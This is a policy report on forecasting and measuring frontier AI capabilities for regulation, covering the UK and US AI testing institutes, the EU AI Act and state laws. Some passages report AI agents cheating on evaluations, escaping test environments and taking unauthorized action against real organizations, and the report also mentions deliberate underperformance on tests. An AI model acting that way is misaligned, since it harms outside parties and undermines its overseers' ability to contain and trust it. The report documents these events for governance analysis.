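Evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would observe a waiting period like Amodei's. Testing describes a model's capability better than loss does, but nearly all of it requires a finished model. Kaplan's plan would restrict what a company does with a dangerous model, but would leave loss as the only basis for deciding not to train it.

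### Predicting from models that already exist

Academic researchers can't afford to train a long series of large models, so many look for patterns in the models that others have released. The best-known example is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models and used principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying quantities that explain most of the variation in a dataset. Three such quantities explained nearly all the differences between the models' scores.

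Within a family of models built the same way, the underlying ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each family has its own line because some families get more ability than others from the same compute. The method then uses an S-shaped curve to relate ability to the score on a harder task. Ruan and colleagues used this method to show that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly were predictable from weaker models, and that GPT-4's results as an agent were predictable from simpler tests.

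The approach is similar to Epoch's index, which also reduces many scores to one. To forecast a model before training, though, a researcher has to know which family's line to use. That is easy for a larger member of a known family, but if the model uses a new training recipe, nobody knows the line until the developer has trained at least a few small versions.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for predicting benchmark scores. Some predict a score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure, such as a model's main underlying ability or its Elo rating (a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer), and then convert it into a benchmark score. The researchers tested the methods on past data, fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones.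 They then forecast that the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the start of 2026. The best score by then was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

An error of six percentage points after about a year is a good result, but this benchmark was relatively easy to forecast because developers were all trying to improve on it and scores can't go above 100%. Forecasters would have far less data on a rarely tested ability, such as evading a monitor.

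### Rating what a task demands

All these methods predict average scores. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who has worked on measuring machine intelligence for decades, wants to predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach he and his colleagues take.

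Zhou and colleagues start with 18 scales that describe what a task demands, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of particular fields, and how unusual the task is. Each scale has written criteria for levels from 0 to 5 and above. They had an AI model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, then gave the questions to 15 models to profile each model's abilities on the same scales. A model's ability in logical reasoning, for instance, is roughly the level of demand at which its success rate falls to one half.

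A simple statistical model can then learn from an AI model's past successes and failures to predict whether it will answer a new question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings. For well-known AI models such as GPT-4o, these predictions were right about 88% of the time. That accuracy is less impressive if the AI model gets most of the questions right. If it gets 80% right, always predicting success will also be right 80% of the time.

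The scales are attractive for regulation because they describe tasks independently of any model. A regulator could list the demands of a dangerous task, such as planning an attack on a power grid, and see which models' profiles come close to meeting them, without having a model attempt the task. When a model is predicted to fail, its profile also shows which demand is too high, which makes the method easier to defend in court than a single number.

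The method can't yet forecast the performance of future models. The ability profile comes from testing a finished model, so predicting an untrained one would require extrapolating all 18 abilities from earlier models. The method also works on single questions with clear answers, while the dangerous tasks that regulators worry about may take an AI agent days. A long project can fail at any of hundreds of points, and rating the project as a whole would miss most of them.

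### How past forecasts turned out

The third group makes predictions about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a large tournament in 2022. Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute scored the near-term questions in 2025 and found that the experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. One question was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

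The errors all went in the same direction, so they probably reflect a shared misjudgment of the pace of progress rather than bad luck on four questions. The superforecasters did worse than the experts despite having better general forecasting records. The institute has since started a panel of several hundred experts who answer new questions about AI every month. The more frequent questions will show sooner whether this panel also underestimates the pace, but many of its forecasts can't be checked until 2030 or later.

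AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, runs a yearly survey in which anyone can predict benchmark scores and other figures for the end of the year. Respondents to its 2025 survey were fairly close on benchmarks but greatly underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies. Predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting three. The respondents were also self-selected, and many of them follow AI closely.

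The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. That August, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, including an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Another forum user replied that the steeper of the project's curves predicted a horizon of four hours by the end of the year. A third pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, when the best model scored about 75%.

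Both criticisms held up. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes in February 2026, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still about 81% at the end of 2025. In early 2026 the project graded its own predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that one year in the scenario takes about 18 months. But the first critic had also guessed that GPT-5 would be the biggest release of the year, and within months Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon.

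Cotra had the advantage of working at METR, yet forecast the time horizon first too low and then too high within about two months. Forecasting errors also change direction from group to group and from one year to the next, so a regulator can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. Such forecasts are more useful for deciding when the laws and inspectors for a cap should be ready than for deciding whether a company may begin a particular training run.

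### What outsiders can forecast

Anyone can forecast frontier capability by date, because the ECI, METR's time horizons and most benchmark scores are public. Pimpale and colleagues' methods based on release dates need nothing from developers. They predict how capable the industry's best model will be, but they don't predict which company will build it or whether a particular planned run will cross a limit. They also assume that unreleased models aren't far ahead of public ones.

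Outsiders can use observational scaling laws without private data for families of open-weight models whose developers publish the training compute. For closed models, they have to estimate the compute, and they don't know how much the training recipe has changed since the last release. Demand profiles require only asking a model questions and recording its answers, but outsiders can't do this until the developer offers access to the model.

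Only the developer can make the forecast that a ban on training runs would need. The losses of its small experimental models, its training data and its plans for reinforcement learning are private, and outsiders can't reconstruct them from a finished product. Outsiders can use the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released to check how loss and capability have been related so far, but those curves cover models that the companies had already trained. A regulator could also require each company to file its predicted loss and capability score before a large run begins. It could then compare the prediction with the result, and after several runs it would know how large that company's forecasting errors usually are.

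## Government AI security institutes

Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. They mostly look for specific dangers, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, rather than placing every model on one general scale. They share many of their results only with governments and developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish enough to show how they work.

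### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public overview. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards, and AI's influence on people.

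UK AISI compares models with human experts in chemistry and biology. The experts scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions, and leading models had passed both figures by the time of the report. These baselines help officials interpret a score such as 50%, which sounds poor but beats the experts in both subjects. But the questions can't show whether a model would help an amateur in a laboratory. That requires an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it with only an internet search, for example.

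### One cyber evaluation from task to result

UK AISI measures hacking ability much as METR measures software skill. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AISI, May 2026) explains the method.

Each task is a self-contained computer system with a weakness that the model has to find and exploit. The model might have to attack a website, or figure out how a program works without seeing its source code. UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The model attempts the tasks with simple software for using tools and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI uses the results to calculate the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

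Doing this for each new leading model gives a trend. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, at the same success rate. The agreement is reassuring because METR uses a different set of tasks.

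Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend implied. We can't easily tell by how much, because this suite, like METR's, is nearly saturated. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

UK AISI describes the fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and adds that the evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. It tracks the trend to help governments prepare, which takes less precision than a decision about a particular training run.

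UK AISI runs harder tests on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many connected steps. The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, since a model that succeeds in 6 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The ranges have no active defenders, so success shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly protected network once it is inside.

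UK AISI first tested a checkpoint, or saved state, of Mythos Preview that did not complete Cooling Tower. A later checkpoint completed both ranges. If a regulator had approved the model by name after the first test, the approval would also have covered the later checkpoint, including an ability that no tester had yet seen.

### How the token budget changes the result

UK AISI deliberately holds models back with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, because without it the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. According to UK AISI, such limits used to matter little because older models got stuck early and gained nothing from extra tokens.

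UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave frontier models much larger token budgets than earlier tests did. About 8% of the cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the researchers compared how long people took with the fewest tokens any model needed. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long takes a model roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The data varied a lot around this trend.

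Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises frontier models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The same models would therefore meet a legal limit of 8 hours when tested with the smaller budget but exceed it with the larger one.

The budget also affects the growth rate, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. UK AISI's result weakens the case for limiting the pace of progress rather than setting fixed ceilings. METR's growth rate had seemed robust enough to support that case, but a company and a regulator could measure very different rates by choosing different token budgets.

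The right token budget for a test depends on who might misuse the model. A regulator could choose the amount that a criminal group might spend, but would have to keep raising the number of tokens as they get cheaper. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how performance changes. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Either would help a regulator defend its choice of budget.

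Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

### Inspect and the problem of misleading scores

In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, the open-source software it uses to run its evaluations. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer. The procedure can include tools and several rounds of dialogue, and the scorer can be another AI model. UK AISI has also published dozens of ready-made tests. CAISI uses Inspect too, which makes it easier for the two institutes to run the same test, although each chooses its own prompts and budgets.

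Inspect keeps a transcript of each attempt, and evaluators need to read these because a score can understate or overstate a model's ability. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 of them. Some models refused a task or had trouble with a tool, and automatic scoring can count either as a lack of ability. Cheating can inflate a score, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

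These tests can also do harm. During a routine cyber evaluation this year, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. UK AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain, and tightened the security of its test systems. Measuring a model's full hacking ability requires giving it powerful tools and plenty of time, so any government that wants to do this must also be able to contain the model.

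### The US center and its general scale

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its guidance is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited comments until March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models.

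NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a companion report on margins of error. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on questions of that kind in general. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is 80%, but the 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from about 74% to 86%. A regulator would need the interval, because the 200 questions matter only as a sample of what the model can do.

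Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new government agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But CAISI's most detailed public reports are about Chinese models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

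CAISI built a general scale for these comparisons, although the institutes usually test one danger at a time. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) covers five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch, but with the same slope for every question, and scales the results so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

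Unlike Epoch, CAISI uses the results on individual questions. It also gives each of the five fields equal weight, so adding a mathematics benchmark doesn't make mathematics count for more, although the choice to count it for a fifth is still a judgment.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. A selection of CAISI's results shows where most of the gap comes from:

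| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |

The two models are close on the last three benchmarks, which are public and often appear in developers' reports. They are far apart on the first three, two of which use questions that developers can't easily train on. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its suite before it saw the results. But the size of the gap depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the suite.

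In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model on both a general scale and a cyber scale. GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but its cyber capabilities matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. This supports the worry that a cap on a general score could miss progress in hacking.

The same report shows that a model's score can depend on its developer's help with elicitation. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A company close to a legal limit would not share Z.ai's incentive to help CAISI get a high score.

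### The June 2026 executive order

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order never mentions CAISI.

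The order also sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing, but Lawfare points out that "voluntary" means something different to a company that sells to the federal government. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only.

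The government has not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, lists questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could prevent UK AISI from testing American models before release.

Fellows writing for the Federation of American Scientists object that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should stay secret, but argues that the government should disclose which kinds of capability count and what evidence it requires. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a company can't plan to stay below a threshold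 without knowing what it measures.

CAISI also seems to have had little influence when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models in June. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI had apparently done its testing days earlier, but the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between people close to the president.

### The international network

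Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it now concentrates on how to test AI.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers to always score different models' answers in the same way, but says the prompts and settings can vary with the purpose of the test. Identical prompts make the procedure uniform but may suit one model better than another. Tailoring the prompts to each model brings the results closer to its best performance, but the results then depend on how much effort the tester put into each model. A regulator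 enforcing a cap would need tailored prompts and a rule for how much effort is enough.

The guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out evaluations of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Regulators would most need an agreed method in those areas, since the dangers that concern governments often involve agents and long tasks.

The national institutes do quite different work:

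- **Japan:** The institute publishes guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- **Singapore:** The government's technology regulator publishes a starter kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications built on language models. Singapore also has Moonshot, a testing tool with many public benchmarks built in.
- **South Korea:** The institute belongs to a state electronics research center and studies and evaluates AI risks.
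- **Canada:** The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the initials CAISI with the American center, mainly funds and coordinates research.
- **India:** The institute, which is outside the network, works through universities and other partners on projects such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias.
- **China:** The China AI Safety and Development Association, also outside the network, links existing institutions. One of these, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has tested frontier models for risks that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation.

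### Whether two institutes get the same result

A cap that applied in several countries would need their institutes to reach the same conclusion about a model. The UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2025 members of the network ran a joint exercise to improve methods for testing AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

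*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed recent example. Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

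The two institutes published a single set of results, so readers can't tell whether each would have reached the same figures alone. In an earlier evaluation, published on July 8, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint report gave the score as 24% without explaining the change. The difference is small compared with Mythos Preview's score of 57%, but it could determine whether a model near a legal limit is found to exceed it.

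Differences in setup can have larger effects. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it allowed only 500,000 weighted tokens per task on that benchmark. But CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, two sets of questions that need no tools. On this limited evidence, simple question tests are easier to reproduce than tests of agents.

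The institutes agree more closely on how far one model is behind another. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI used different cyber tests, and its result for GLM-5.2 implies a gap of about four months. A rule that compared a new model with a named older one could therefore work even if differences between institutes made a fixed score unworkable.

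### Who could set a limit

No institute described here has a mandate to set a limit on general capability. According to LawAI, the Seoul Statement of Intent, a 2024 agreement between governments, describes the institutes' role as supporting safety research, testing and guidance. Germany is planning an institute whose mandate is unsettled but seems to focus on cybersecurity. UK AISI is not a regulator and has access to unreleased models only when developers cooperate. CAISI measures general capability in practice, but a high score has no automatic legal consequence.

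The NSA's threshold is the closest existing thing to a capability limit, but it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be excellent at AI research and remain below it. Crossing the threshold leads to early government access, but the order doesn't stop the developer from training or releasing the model.

Some proposals would give CAISI a larger role. OpenAI has suggested making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models and having it measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That would make a government body responsible for the measurement that a limit on pace needs most. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers letting CAISI decide whether a model is safe to release, though that check would come only after training.

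## The EU AI Office and legal thresholds

The EU AI Act already sets a legal threshold for powerful general-purpose AI, which the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces. A developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The developer may still train, use and sell the model, so the threshold is not a capability cap, but a government that wanted a cap could copy much of the procedure.

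### How a model crosses the EU threshold

The Act applies to general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The definition can exclude a model above that threshold if it lacks "significant generality" and include one below it that handles a wide range of tasks well.

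Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text, includes in this category any model with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials may use benchmarks to judge this, but the article specifies no benchmark or score. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

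Under the presumption, the Commission needs only a count of operations, not proof of how capable a model is. A developer that disagrees has to supply the evidence.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows in advance that it will cross the threshold, so it may have to report the model before training begins. In the same notification, the company can argue that its model is an exception, for example because it is much weaker than the best models. The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end only if the Commission agrees and tells the company so, so a weak argument does not delay them.

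A company that objects before training has no test results, so it must rely on a forecast. That is tolerable if a failed objection only means the company has to test its model. Under a cap, the company could lose the right to build the model because it couldn't prove before training what the model would be unable to do.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which fall into three groups:

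- the model's size, data and training compute
- its abilities, including benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, meaning how many businesses and people use it

This lets the Commission include a small but unusually capable model. It also means the Commission considers popularity as well as capability. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, while a stronger model kept for internal use may have no registered users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

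Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical changes, such as better algorithms, make this necessary. The Commission can change the number or add new thresholds. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object and can extend this period by another three.

### What a developer has to do

Developers of models with systemic risk, including open-weight models, must evaluate them with standardized methods and up-to-date tools. The evaluations must include attempts to make the models misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from theft.

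Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. A company can comply with the Act by following the code or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. The code's safety chapter concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. In many cases the developer must also bring in outside evaluators.

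The code also requires developers to forecast their progress. Each company defines its own tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. A regulator enforcing a cap would need this kind of estimate, but for a named training run and on a scale shared by all companies.

The duties depend on who counts as the developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes over the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add 9 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning without becoming responsible for the result. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability, as the difference between GPT-4o and o1 showed, so a cap with this rule would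 have a large loophole.

### Who helps the AI Office measure

*Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, requires thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, helps find such predictors. Its pool of experts contributed to the guidelines, and in 2025 the Centre published a collection of outside studies on general-purpose models. One of these, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), deals with the number of users.

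Generality needs to be measured separately because an average score may not reflect it. If one model scores 60% in each of ten subjects, and another scores 100% in six of them and zero in the other four, both average 60%, but the first is more general. A profile of separate abilities, like the one Hernández-Orallo and colleagues produce, would show the difference.

A scientific panel of independent experts also advises the AI Office. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then designate the model or evaluate it. The panel can therefore flag a model that the compute threshold misses, but it needs some evidence of what the model can do, and the company holds most of that evidence if the model is unreleased.

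The AI Office also buys technical help. In 2025 it invited bids for work on the code's main risks and for software to test AI agents. These contracts could give it tests that no developer controls. But they focus on particular dangers, as the national institutes mostly do, and the Commission could not use a good test for biological risk to judge whether 10^25 FLOP is still the right threshold.

### Enforcement and the research exemption

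The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Withdrawal comes closest to a cap, but the Commission has to point to a broken rule or a serious risk, and high capability alone isn't enough. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

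*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The first cases may concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

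The Commission could open formal proceedings this month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies may have a defense, because both incidents happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach that market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the tests.

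People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The rules give some support for this, since developers must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to test their models in isolation, but the models attacked real organizations. If either company was already selling the model it was testing, the exemption would be harder to claim. The question may reach the EU's Court of Justice, which alone can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

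The answer matters for limits on pace because they would have to cover models that a developer uses only for its own research. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others. But a company could say that its AI researcher is working only on the next model and not on any current product. If the courts accepted that, the EU would need a new law to limit internal use, however low it set the threshold.

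### California and New York

Two American states use a threshold ten times as high. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires the larger of these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state gets some power to check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

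New York's RAISE Act uses the same number and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York originally defined these large developers by compute but switched to California's revenue test in an amendment. The same amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Companies that only use or host other developers' models are exempt, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

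Davis Polk notes that both states count later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The EU total is also cumulative, so a developer can't stay below either threshold by moving computation into a later stage of its own training.

| | EU | California and New York |
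|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Other ways to include a model | Commission can designate it | None based on capability |
| Result of crossing | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Mainly transparency and incident reports |

Neither state bans more capable models. A company could train one with 10^28 FLOP and comply fully by publishing the required documents and reporting safety incidents.

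### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will fall below both thresholds within two years:

| When | Compute needed | EU threshold | State thresholds | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | Above | Exactly at the limit | 32,000 |
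| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | Above | Below | 5,400 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below | 900 |

The chip counts assume that each Nvidia H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Thousands of companies and universities could afford the electricity for 900 chips but not for 32,000, and 900 chips are much easier to hide.

The model would fall below the EU threshold after about 15 months. The estimate of sixfold gains is uncertain, and the separate figures for Meta's three Llama families give a range of 9 to 20 months. Even 20 months is short compared with the time it usually takes to pass a law.

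The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, two years and four months ago. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, a developer can now use about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the time. That is just above the threshold the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. This estimate assumes that algorithms have improved as fast for small models as for large ones, which Ho and colleagues couldn't check.

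This doesn't necessarily mean that the EU should lower its threshold to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Act is meant to pick out the most advanced models, and if developers use more compute every year, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It finds that a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover only about 15 new models a year. Epoch AI also concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

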